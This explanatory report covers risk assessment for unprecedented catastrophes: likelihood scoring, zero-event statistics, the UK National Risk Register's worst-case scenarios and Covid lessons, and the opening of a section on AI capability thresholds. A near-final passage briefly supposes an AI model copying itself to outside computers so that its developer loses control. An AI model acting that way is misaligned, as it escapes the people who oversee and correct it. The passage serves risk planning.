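# Managing unprecedented risks without frequency estimates: capability thresholds, reasonable worst-case scenarios and conditional analysis

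## Why a never-seen event has no usable frequency

Risk management means identifying what could go wrong in an organisation, deciding which dangers matter most and acting on them. Most of its methods rely on past experience. Insurers know roughly how many houses burn down in a year, and hospitals count their infections. Some dangers, such as a mass-casualty biological attack planned with the help of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, have never happened, so there is no count to use. Companies that build the most capable AI models still have to decide how much to prepare for such an event, when to hold a model back and where to spend their safety budget, and regulators have to decide whether to accept their reasoning.

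Planners can use three methods when they don't know how often a harm occurs. They can act when a model reaches a stated capability, plan for a reasonable worst case, or work out what would follow if a stated condition held. Each method replaces a step in ordinary risk scoring, which works well for house fires but badly for unprecedented catastrophes.

### The register and its likelihood column

The ordinary tool for managing risk is the risk register, an organisation's list of its risks, usually with a likelihood and impact score for each. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out the routine. Staff describe each risk as a cause and its effect, estimate the event's probability and the loss it would bring, multiply the two to get the "exposure", and sort the list by exposure. Staff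 who prefer words to dollar figures rate likelihood and impact as low, moderate or high, then find the overall rating in a likelihood-impact matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other.

In a worked example from a companion NIST volume, a company learns that a hacking group is targeting its industry. It polls its security leaders, who put the chance of an attack on the payroll system at 50% to 70%, with a mean of 60%. A successful attack would most likely cost $2.0 million, so the register shows an exposure of $1.2 million. That figure multiplies the chance of any attack, successful or not, by the cost of a successful one. In a separate ransomware example, NIST multiplies a 70% chance of being targeted by a 30% chance that the attack works, and gets 21%. Applying the same 30% to the payroll case, as an illustration, would reduce the exposure to $360,000.

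A likelihood score therefore depends heavily on how the event is defined. Many registers score likelihood in bands, or ranges of probability, such as 1% to 5% in five years (the UK government rates national risks on a scale of this kind). Before choosing a band, the person filling in the register has to decide what counts as the event and over what period. NIST asks for one time frame across the whole register, and for estimates that allow for safeguards already in place or planned. The person also has to decide how severe an event to score. The UK government's risk guidance, *The Orange Book Management of Risk*, updated in 2025, bases the impact rating on the "most credible worst-case scenario". If the likelihood score covers any data breach but the impact score covers the worst credible one, multiplying them combines the likelihood of one event with the impact of another.

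The person scoring the risk still needs a fairly precise probability, because the top of a 1% to 5% band is only five times the bottom. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* warns that experts who know the layout of the matrix may bias their estimates, consciously or not. Past data would expose a badly biased score, but without data, a colleague who disagrees can offer only another opinion.

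Leaving the cell blank also has a drawback. *The Orange Book* points out that an organisation without a common standard cannot compare its risks or add them up.

### Counted and judged probabilities

The likelihood cell can hold either a frequency estimate or a judged probability. A frequency estimate is a probability derived from how often an event has occurred in comparable past cases. NIST gives the example of a retailer that checks a year of its website's logs and finds 7.5 hours of downtime, with no single outage longer than four hours. A judged probability, such as the security leaders' 60%, states someone's degree of belief, with or without past cases to support it. *The Orange Book* allows both kinds, because it lets people determine likelihood "objectively or subjectively", and the two look the same once they are in the column. NIST warns that risk analysis without supporting data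 amounts to "little more than a guess".

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The standard example is a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory. There is no large set of sufficiently similar enlargements, so Knight thought it meaningless to speak of calculating the chance of error from past cases.

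Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty allows for putting numbers on unique events, though people sometimes cite Knight as if it ruled this out. Knight insisted that the manufacturer forms a probability judgement, and often a second judgement about how far to trust the first. Knight also treated the distinction as a matter of degree, because nothing is absolutely unique and anyone can build a class of similar cases by defining similarity loosely enough. Knight even held that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to a single decision taken in isolation.

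A decision-maker facing a never-seen event lacks the advantages that a group of similar cases provides. An insurer with many thousands of houses can treat fires as a predictable annual cost, and will soon notice if its assumed rate is wrong. Knight thought that a sensible person seldom regards a gamble as wholly isolated, because other gambles will follow and the errors will partly cancel. He made an exception for decisions that put one's whole fortune or life at stake. A catastrophe falls under that exception because there may be no later gambles to offset a bad estimate. How well experts judge such probabilities is a separate, empirical question.

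### How much an empty record is worth

Ten years without an event is some evidence that its annual probability is small, but weaker evidence than most people expect. Statisticians call estimating a probability from zero occurrences a zero-numerator problem.

Surgeons run into it whenever they report a series of operations without a death. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the calculation to them, and it carries over directly to years. Suppose the event has the same probability *p* in every year, and that the years are independent. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now look for the value of *p* at which a clear run of that length would be a 5% fluke:

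(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Any higher probability would make a record with no events even less likely, so this value is the 95% upper bound on the annual probability. When *n* is above about 30, the bound is very close to 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three. The table gives the exact bound for several record lengths, and the last column converts it into the chance of at least one event in five years.

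| Clear years | Upper bound, per year | Rule of three (3/*n*) | Upper bound, over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | not meaningful | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 78% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 14% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 4.9% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Ten years without the event are compatible with an annual chance of about one in four. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes roughly 3,000 such years. Justifying the band of 1% to 5% in five years from the record alone would take about 290 such years just to rule out the higher bands. Eypasch found the same weakness in the surgical literature. None of the published series under review reported a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb, yet the upper bounds on the risk ran from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

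The true figure may be far lower than an upper bound, so the bound is not a best guess. For a single estimate, Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, offer the formula 2/(5*n*), which gives 4% a year after ten years without an event. The formula is handy, but it can make a short record look more reassuring than it is. In one of their examples, 1 in 100 sepsis cases nationally ends in an avoidable death, and a hospital that has changed its procedures sees none in 50 patients. The formula gives 0.8%, which they read as an improvement. But a hospital that had changed nothing, and still ran at the national rate, would see no avoidable deaths in 50 patients about 61% of the time.

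Alternatively, a Bayesian analyst states a prior, which describes what they believed before seeing the data, and then updates it. The choice of prior hardly matters when there is plenty of data, but it matters a great deal when no events have been observed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) applied a family of priors that statisticians regard as neutral to ten trials without an event. The 95% upper bound on the event's probability ranged from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on the prior.

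Real background knowledge does help. One example is a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 patients per 10,000, and the new one has caused none in 167 patients. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 1.8%. If the analyst assumes beforehand that the new agent is probably much like the old one, the bound drops to 0.11%. Nearly all of that sixteenfold reduction comes from the assumption, which is reasonable because the old agent has a long history. A catastrophe that has never occurred in any form has no comparable history to support such an assumption.

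Entering the upper bound "to be on the safe side" doesn't solve the problem either. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound on the test's false-alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that the baby had the disorder, while using their best estimate of the rate gave 5.3%. The cautious choice therefore made the disorder look less likely. A register that gave 26% a year to every event missing from the company's own ten years of records would also mislead, because it would rank a meteorite strike on head office above most ordinary fires.

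### When the years are not alike

This calculation assumes that the clear years are comparable. The interval requires independent events and a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* for the textbook *Statistics for Business* states. Gallbladder operations roughly meet these conditions, but AI development does not. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says in introducing its report *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* that models went from near-zero to meaningful success on expert-level security challenges within months. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes AI as changing computer security more broadly, and faster than society's usual protective mechanisms can follow.

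A year in which no model could help much with an attack is weak evidence about a year in which models can. In a similar medical case, where a hospital changes its procedure for inserting feeding tubes, Quigley and colleagues sensibly count the 125 insertions since the change separately from the 500 before it. If a new generation of models restarts the count in the same way, *n* may be 1, and the bound is then 95%. The old years arguably deserve some weight, and the probability may even have fallen, because safeguards have improved along with the models. But how much weight the old years deserve is a judgement that cannot be settled from the empty record.

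Pooling ten developers with ten event-free years each would give 100 company-years and a bound of 3% per company per year, but that bound assumes the years are independent. They are far from independent, because the developers face many of the same attackers, probably depend on some of the same software, and all operated during the same period of weaker models.

A record may also be empty because nobody noticed the events. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find zero recorded harms to ask how thoroughly and for how long harms were monitored. The same advice applies to data theft, which leaves the original in place. NIST describes intruders who copy confidential files without disrupting anything, including some who improve the condition of a victim's systems to keep them available for later use.

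### Three substitutes

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which its developer should apply stronger safeguards. The developer tests for the ability instead of estimating how often the harm will occur. The threshold usually comes with an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches that level, the developer will have specified safeguards in place or delay work. The trade outlet TechInformed, summarising a 2026 report on AI safety, says companies' safety frameworks increasingly rely on such commitments. Someone still has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to need a threshold, which involves judging what people would do with them.

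A reasonable worst-case scenario is the worst plausible form of a risk, after planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. It gives them something definite to prepare for, such as a number of casualties or a length of disruption. Planners still have to judge likelihood when they decide what is plausible and what is highly unlikely.

Conditional scenario analysis means working out the consequences of a stated condition without estimating how likely the condition is. A developer might assume that a thief already has a copy of its model and trace what the thief could do next, which defences would still work, and how soon anyone would find out. The developer still has to judge likelihood when choosing which conditions to analyse, because nobody has time to analyse them all.

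These methods may serve three decisions. The first is which events to prepare for by writing plans, buying equipment and running exercises. The second is at what point a developer delays training or release. The third is which dangers to fund first, which means comparing money spent on one danger with the same money spent on another. A risk register multiplies likelihood by impact to make this comparison.

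### Three entries in an imaginary register

A hypothetical AI developer with three entries in its risk register illustrates the differences. Each entry follows the cause-and-effect form that NIST recommends.

*A criminal exploits a flaw in the company's website and copies confidential customer data, leading to lost revenue and fines.* This is close to NIST's sample entry. Many firms hold customer data behind a website, so the developer can start with a frequency estimate based on what has happened to similar organisations.

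*An intruder or an employee copies the weights of the company's most capable model.* Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Thefts of other trade secrets offer a loose comparison, which Knight thought one could always find by relaxing the standard of similarity. The developer's own clean record is evidence that no theft has occurred only to the extent that the developer could have detected one.

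No malicious group has used the developer's model to plan and carry out a biological attack that caused mass casualties, so there are no past cases to count. The developer can study earlier biological attacks, but those attackers had no such model, so the cases can't show how much difference the model would make, which is what the developer needs to know.

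## Writing a reasonable worst-case scenario: the UK method and its record

Governments also have to plan for emergencies with few or no precedents, and the UK has had a formal procedure for doing so since 2005. Officials now keep a classified National Security Risk Assessment, which covers the most serious emergencies that could hit the country or its interests abroad, and publish an unclassified version called the National Risk Register. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) counts 95 entries, which include pandemics, power cuts, heatwaves and terrorist attacks.

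For each entry, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, estimate the damage it would do and plan for damage on that scale. They assume that a country ready for a very bad flood can also cope with an ordinary one. They still have to judge likelihood twice, first when they decide how bad to make the scenario and again when they score it.

### From a long list to a dot on a matrix

Departments start by choosing which risks to enter. A methodology paper for the 2019 assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (the public inquiry into the country's handling of the pandemic), sets out the criteria. An entry must be a legally defined civil emergency or a serious threat to national security, it must do considerable harm, and its consequences should not simply repeat those of another entry. There must also be a credible possibility of it happening in the next two years. For accidents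 and natural hazards, "credible" generally means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the coming year. For attacks, it means evidence that somebody has both the intent and the capability, and that the UK is vulnerable. The 2016 paper, also among the Inquiry's documents, set the threshold at a 1 in 20,000 chance over five years, which is the same annual rate.

A danger that has never occurred can fail this first test for lack of evidence. Officials set aside both the candidates they cannot assess and those they think too unlikely, and call them "risks under review". The absence of past cases can't show which of these two groups a danger belongs in. By the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 years without an occurrence to show that an annual chance is below 1 in 100,000. The test for attacks is more useful, because evidence of intent and capability can exist before anybody has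 attacked. For example, investigators might find a group that wants to spread a disease, and laboratory tests might show how much an AI model would help it.

The department responsible for the risk then drafts the scenario, which has to describe the outcome precisely enough for someone to score it. The 2016 paper's example is a flood that affects up to 360,000 properties for up to 14 days. For terrorism, the paper recommends a single entry for a bomb in a crowded place, because "terrorism" would be too broad to plan for and one type of explosive at one named site would be too narrow. The casualties and rubble would be much the same in a shopping centre as in a street.

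While drafting, the department also excludes highly unlikely extremes, though the 2026 guide gives no number for "highly unlikely". The 2019 paper says the scenario should be challenging yet plausible, and that a common standard stops officials from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. The 1 in 100,000 threshold is the closest thing to a numerical limit, but it is only the minimum likelihood for entry, and a department could meet it with either a fairly mild scenario or a terrible one.

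Officials then assess the scenario's impact. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) lists seven kinds of impact: on human welfare, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, international relations and public behaviour (including outrage). Officials score each from 0 to 5 and combine the scores into one. In the 2020 register, which the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* reproduces, one to eight deaths gave a risk the lowest fatality level and more than 1,000 gave it the highest, so an industrial disaster that killed 1,100 people would get the same fatality score as a pandemic that killed 800,000.

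Likelihood is the chance that the scenario will occur at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious risks because threats from people change faster. The 2026 register has five likelihood bands.

| Band | Chance within the period | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Less than 1 in 500 |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 |
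| 3 | 1% to 5% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 20 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 1 in 20 to 1 in 4 |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1 in 4 |

The top band starts at only 25% because, as the Cabinet Office explains, everything in the assessment is fairly unlikely. The middle bands each span a factor of five. If the old entry threshold still applies, the bottom band spans a factor of 40, from 0.005% to 0.2% over five years. Many unprecedented catastrophes would presumably fall in that band, so they would get the same score even if some were many times more likely than others.

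Departments estimate the likelihood of floods and accidents from data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability, then convert the result to a percentage using the intelligence profession's standard scale. Both kinds of percentage go on the same axis. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* acknowledged that malicious risks tended to come out as more likely because of the way intelligence analysts work, and that officials had less confidence in those scores. Using a five-year period for floods and accidents but a two-year period for attacks also distorts the comparison. If a storm and a cyber attack each have a 2% chance per year, the storm's chance over five years is 9.6%, which is band 4, while the cyber attack's chance over two years is 4.0%, which is band 3.

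Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities, local bodies and government then challenge the draft. The Cabinet Office asked them to supply missing information, point out uncertainties, resolve inconsistent impact scores, help explain impacts more clearly and identify long-term trends. Two of these tasks concern impact, and none explicitly covers the likelihood score, although experts could raise it when pointing out uncertainties.

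Finally, officials plot each scenario as a dot on a likelihood-impact matrix, with lines extending from the dot to show uncertainty. The dot's position affects what kind of planning the risk needs. In the 2019 paper, risks in the red corner generally need their own plans, risks of limited or moderate impact can rely on general plans, and severe but less likely risks need a case-by-case decision.

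Planners also use the scenarios without regard to their likelihood scores. They look across all the entries for the worst instance of each consequence, such as deaths or lost electricity, and treat it as a national planning assumption. In 2019 the assumption for excess deaths over a prolonged period was 820,000, which came from the influenza scenario. That number depended entirely on the decision about how severe an influenza pandemic to imagine.

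### One hazard, three bands

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the choice of scenario. Suppose experts agree that, over the next five years, a hazard has a 15% chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people, a 1.5% chance of causing one that kills at least 10,000, and a 0.15% chance of causing one that kills at least 100,000. The department still has to choose one scenario to write down.

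| Scenario | Chance in five years | Likelihood band | Fatality level, 2020 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 deaths | 15% | 4 | Highest (just) |
| At least 10,000 deaths | 1.5% | 3 | Highest |
| At least 100,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1 | Highest |

All three scenarios easily clear the threshold for entry, and a reasonable person could defend any of them as the worst plausible case. The reported likelihood falls from high for the first scenario to the lowest band for the last, but the fatality score stays the same because all three reach the top of the scale. A more cautious department that prepares for 100,000 deaths therefore makes its hazard look *less* urgent on the matrix.

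Finer scoring would not fully solve the problem. Multiplying each chance by its number of deaths gives 150 in all three rows, so the product can't be used to choose between the scenarios. It also understates the hazard. The chance of between 1,000 and 10,000 deaths is 13.5%, the chance of between 10,000 and 100,000 is 1.35%, and the chance of 100,000 or more is 0.15%. Even if every event kills only the minimum for its range, the average is 135 + 135 + 150, or 420 deaths, which is nearly three times the figure for any single scenario.

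The example also relies on the convention that each percentage is the chance of an event *at least* as bad as the scenario. The chance that a flood will affect exactly 360,000 properties for exactly 14 days is close to zero, and every added detail makes it smaller. A similar problem arose with animal diseases in the 2019 assessment. Foot and mouth disease might be unlikely to break out in a given period, but the chance that at least one of the many exotic animal diseases would break out was much higher, and a register that scored only foot and mouth would not show that higher chance.

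Officials made a related mistake with a real hazard when they paired the probability of any pandemic with the death toll from a reasonable worst case. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, a briefing note put the annual chance of a pandemic at 3%, based on three pandemics in the twentieth century, and gave the impact as 750,000 deaths in the reasonable worst case. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, from July 2024, quotes the note.

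The mismatch changes the band. A 3% annual chance is 14% over five years, which is band 4. The 2019 assessment described its influenza scenario as similar to the 1918 pandemic and added that milder ones were more likely. If only one of the century's three pandemics was like that scenario, the annual chance is 1% and the five-year chance is 4.9%, which is band 3.

Even that figure is uncertain, although pandemics are among the better-documented catastrophes. One event in a hundred years is compatible with an annual rate between about 0.03% and 5.6%, using a standard 95% interval and assuming a constant rate. Over five years, that is a chance of between 0.13% and 24%, so a century of records would fit every band from 1 to 4.

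Changing the period over which likelihood is measured can also move a risk to a different band. The 2020 register used the same percentages as today's but applied them to a single year, so a pandemic with a 3% annual chance would have been in band 3. When officials switched to a five-year period, the same pandemic belonged in band 4. The 2022 assessment, part of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has released, reported that the likelihood of both its human disease risks had increased. Covid had given officials good reasons to raise their estimates, but the longer period could have accounted for some of the increase.

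The 2016 method partly addressed this problem. Besides the reasonable worst case, each entry included an upper range, which was more severe and less likely, and a lower range, which was milder and more likely. Officials plotted all three on the matrix. For the invented hazard, readers would see 15%, 1.5% and 0.15% as likelihoods for the same hazard, instead of only the figure for the chosen scenario. This takes more work, and experts still have to supply the percentages.

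### Swine flu, volcanic ash and Covid

The UK government's published scenario for the 2009 swine flu pandemic allowed for tens of thousands of deaths in the UK, but the recorded toll was a few hundred. If planners choose a level of severity that a pandemic has a 5% chance of reaching, they should expect a milder outcome 19 times out of 20, so the outcome of a single pandemic is very weak evidence of whether they chose well.

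It does show how easily people mistake a planning scenario for a forecast. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response in 2010, recorded unease about reasonable worst-case scenarios for this reason, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later agreed. A forecaster who said 65 when the answer was 1 would lose credibility, and a planner can lose it too without having forecast anything. Publishing a milder and likelier scenario next to the worst case would make this mistake less likely.

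The ash cloud of April 2010 exposed a weakness in an earlier step, the choice of which risks to assess. Eyjafjallajökull, a volcano in Iceland, erupted and grounded flights across much of Europe for several days, and the national assessment had no scenario for volcanic ash. The danger had precedents, since Icelandic volcanoes erupt often, but the officials who chose the risks had left it out. Scoring the other risks more carefully could not have made up for that omission. By 2020 the register had an entry for volcanic eruptions.

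Covid is the most serious case. Before 2020 the national assessments had only two scenarios for infectious disease in humans, an influenza pandemic and a much smaller outbreak of some other new disease. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry set out the figures.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Other emerging disease: deaths | Other emerging disease: non-fatal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
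| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 | 2,000 |

Covid killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. Planners had considered a deadlier pandemic, an influenza scenario with 820,000 deaths. But they had not considered a pandemic of a new disease other than influenza, and they had no scenario with between 200 and 820,000 deaths.

The smaller scenario came from the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which was also caused by a coronavirus. In 2013 an expert committee had called an outbreak of that size likely and warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. The Department of Health still based the scenario only on SARS, which the Inquiry judged a significant error. In effect, the department treated a larger outbreak as too unlikely to plan for. The 2019 entry recorded low confidence in its assessment and included a caveat that a different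 airborne disease might behave differently, but the scenario stayed at 200 deaths.

Officials thought two scenarios were enough because they assumed that a plan for pandemic influenza would overlap considerably with a plan for any other disease that spreads easily through the air, as the Cabinet Office later explained. The plans do overlap in some areas, since in either case hospitals need beds and staff, and employers have to cope with absences. They had much less in common on how to stop the disease from spreading, because the two scenarios made opposite assumptions about that.

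The influenza scenario left out the effect of countermeasures because planners could not predict how well they would work against an unknown virus. The scenario for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. Each assumption is defensible by itself, but together they meant that planners prepared for a huge epidemic without countermeasures and a small one that was easily contained. Neither scenario required them to work out how to trace the contacts of hundreds of thousands of people. Sir Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, told the Inquiry that the country had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but he also thought it sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails. Planners could serve both purposes by writing two versions of a scenario, one with countermeasures and one without, and labelling them clearly.

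The scenarios also left out the damage a response can do. UK output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. A government board noted in 2022 that the risk assessments still did not fully assess measures such as lockdowns.

A written scenario also doesn't guarantee that a plan exists. From 2008 to 2019, the assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for it, received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own use, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

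A scenario also does not show when to act. By early 2020 all four UK governments knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would be infected, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, a report on the Inquiry's later findings. The Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, nevertheless called February 2020 a "lost month". The explanation from Lord Sedwill, head of the civil service at the time, was that the government concentrated too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was and too little on what was likely to happen, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. The probable outcome was already bad enough to justify action.

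### What the reviewers wanted and what the government changed

The UK's system had a good reputation before Covid. *Building National Resilience*, a white paper from the risk managers' association Airmic, cites the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which rated the UK among the countries best prepared for a pandemic, ahead of Japan and South Korea. After the pandemic began, three reviews criticised the system on different grounds.

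The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the 2019 method in 2021 at the Cabinet Office's request and consulted more than 130 people who worked with it. It made 13 recommendations, including that officials write a range of scenarios for each risk, because different versions of the same emergency can call for different equipment and skills. It also recommended that they stop using likelihood as the main way to set priorities, because nobody can estimate it with much confidence across such a varied list. Some users had said that the exercise compared risks too different to be compared.

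The Academy proposed replacing the likelihood axis with one for preparedness. Officials would build several scenarios for a risk, assess the worst impacts across them, and judge how well the country could prevent, withstand and recover from those impacts. They would prioritise risks with high impact and low preparedness. This helps with unprecedented events because officials can count hospital beds and test an emergency plan even when there are no past cases from which to estimate likelihood.

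A preparedness score can also be wrong. The Academy suggested measuring preparedness with something like the Global Health Security Index, which had rated the UK so highly in 2019. The proposal still requires judgements about likelihood. The Academy wanted organisations to prepare for risks with a "non-zero likelihood", but almost anything has a non-zero likelihood, so someone would have to decide which scenarios were plausible enough to assess. The Academy accepted that likelihood remains useful for natural hazards with good records, and for emergencies where a country can't expand its capacity quickly. It did not investigate how to combine likelihood with the new matrix.

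A House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. In the passage Airmic quotes, the committee wanted the government to involve all elements of society in assessing and planning for risk. Classification limits how many outsiders can check the assessment, and the Academy made a similar point when it asked for a review of the secrecy rules. In its reply, the UK Government welcomed the committee's recommendations on the assessment's content and process and considered them together with the Academy's.

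The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found five flaws in the approach. Officials had relied too heavily on one scenario and its likelihood, planned for the effects of a disease instead of its prevention, neglected how one emergency sets off others, overlooked long-term problems and vulnerable people, and failed to connect the assessment with what the country could do. Hallett rejected the idea that Covid was a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. SARS and MERS, both coronavirus diseases, had caused outbreaks within the previous two decades, so a larger one was foreseeable even though nobody could say how probable it was.

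The Inquiry recommended no longer relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios, and thought that planners should give less weight to likelihood. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, had told it that very unlikely events will still have huge effects if they happen. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's civil contingencies team before the pandemic, objected that it was not reasonable to plan for everything and that the team did not have the capacity to produce several scenarios for a pandemic.

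Hammond's point about resources is fair, since the 2019 assessment covered more than 130 risks and three scenarios for each would have meant about 400. But officials don't need to write the same number of scenarios for every risk. A second pandemic scenario would have taken very few resources compared with the harm at stake, and the two existing disease scenarios were so far apart that officials could have seen the need for one in between without estimating its likelihood. Planners could look for such gaps first and write extra scenarios only where the response would have to be different.

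In its January 2025 response, the UK Government (2025) agreed that officials should not plan from a single scenario in isolation, and said that Cabinet Office guidance already required departments to consider several. It promised to make the variations more prominent and to pilot the Academy's preparedness approach by 2026. It kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for general emergency capabilities, which can be used in many different emergencies. It also described new plans for individual catastrophic risks that include trigger points for escalation. These trigger points address the problem of February 2020 more directly than a better scenario would.

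In a July update, the UK Government (2025) reported that work on the pilot had begun and that a review of the whole method would start late in the year. New expert groups had also examined the assessment. Most of their subjects were kinds of impact, such as human welfare and essential services, so the likelihood scores may still get less outside scrutiny than the impact scores.

The 2022 assessment had already replaced the influenza pandemic scenario with a generic pandemic that could have any route of transmission. In this scenario, half the population falls ill, 4% of those with symptoms need hospital care and 2.5% die. For a population of about 67 million, that means 1.34 million hospital patients and 840,000 deaths. The entry also lists a new coronavirus among its variations. The companion scenario for an emerging disease expanded to include several families of virus, with up to 2,000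 cases and a fatality rate of 25%, or about 500 deaths.

The death tolls in the two scenarios therefore still differed, at 500 and 840,000. This gap matters less than before, because the larger scenario no longer assumes influenza and the smaller one explicitly gives way to it if containment fails. The UK Health Security Agency has started to add detail with its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a reasonable worst-case scenario for each of a larger set of health risks over the next five years. In its announcement, the agency stresses that these scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely to happen.

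The 2025 and 2026 registers changed how often officials review risks, and which risks they include, more than how they assess them. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) was the first edition to draw on a rolling process, in which departments update risks several times a year instead of every two years. This should help with fast-moving technology if someone notices that the technology has changed and reassesses the risk.

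Defence Online (2026) reported that the 2026 edition added seven risks: interference in democracy, a cyber attack on water infrastructure, a cyber attack on data infrastructure, other disruption to data infrastructure, a broad failure of digital systems, disruption to the criminal justice system, and accidental damage to the gas network. Officials also raised the impact rating of a water failure to the highest level after further analysis showed that it would disrupt essential services much more than they had thought. The pandemic entry now covers "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for an unknown future pathogen, with an impact rated catastrophic and a likelihood of 5% to 25%.

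Disease X is a good test of how the method handles an unprecedented risk. By definition nobody has seen the pathogen, but officials can still place it in a likelihood band by treating it as one of a familiar group, pandemics in general. The score is only as good as that comparison, and it is the likelihood of a scenario in which half the population falls ill, which is much worse than most pandemics on record.

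### Why AI has no dot of its own

The 2026 register has no entry for AI as such. The UK Government guide divides risks into acute ones, which are distinct events such as floods that call for an emergency response, and chronic ones, such as climate change, which wear down the economy, security or way of life over many years. The government classes the evolving impact of AI as chronic and assesses it by a separate method.

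The main reason is that a reasonable worst-case scenario needs an event. An official can ask how likely a major flood is within five years, but the same question makes little sense for a technology that people already use every day. To include chronic risks, the 2019 method described them as increases over a set period, such as a sharp rise in organised crime. Officials found those scenarios hard to define and score, and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended a separate but linked process for chronic risks. The 2022 assessment dropped them, and the public register did the same in 2023.

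Owen (2023), in *Climate change dropped from government risk register*, described the change as a major shift and listed AI among the risks removed. The change affected AI less than this suggests, because the matrix in the 2020 register had no entry for AI, though it had entries for antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. In 2025 the government published its first *Chronic risks analysis*, which covers 26 medium- and long-term risks in seven themes, including technology and cybersecurity.

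The Cabinet Office acknowledged in 2023 that advances in AI had implications for both chronic and acute risks. A slow loss of economic competitiveness is chronic, while a biological attack that an AI model helped to plan would be acute, and the register already has entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The government requires the departments that own acute risks to show how chronic ones, including AI, could make them worse. The 2026 guide says that AI can automate cyber attacks, speed them up and lower the barrier to entry.

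In a biological entry, AI would mostly affect the capability part of the likelihood score. An official would have to judge how many groups with the intent to attack could now succeed with a model's help, and whether that number is big enough to move the entry up a band. The bands are wide, so a model could double the chance of an attack from 0.05% to 0.1% in two years without changing the entry's band. A developer therefore couldn't tell from the unchanged score whether its new model had made an attack more likely.

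The arrangement also spreads AI's effects over dozens of entries, each with a different owner. If AI makes many kinds of attack slightly more likely, each department may see only a small change even though the total is large. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, argued that officials should assess vulnerability alongside likelihood for both acute and chronic risks, and look at existing safeguards, the capacity to respond and how fast a crisis would develop. Officials would then at least notice defences weakening before anyone could estimate the chance of an attack.

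An AI emergency unlike anything in the register is harder to accommodate. If a model copied itself to outside computers and its developer lost control of it, some consequences might match those of a cyber attack, and general plans for disrupted services would help. But a department can describe how AI worsens an acute risk only if that risk is already in the register. Officials who assessed infectious diseases before 2020 faced a similar problem, because a coronavirus pandemic fitted neither of the two entries available to them.

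## Setting a capability threshold and the response tied to it

A developer can test whether its new model has made an attack easier, which it can't learn from a national risk register. An if-then commitment makes the developer's safeguards, or a delay, depend on the result. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank.

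### From threat to response

Karnofsky worked through one commitment in detail, starting with a threat model, which describes who would do the harm and how an AI model would help them. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and an AI model that could replace an expert adviser might greatly increase the number who could make one.

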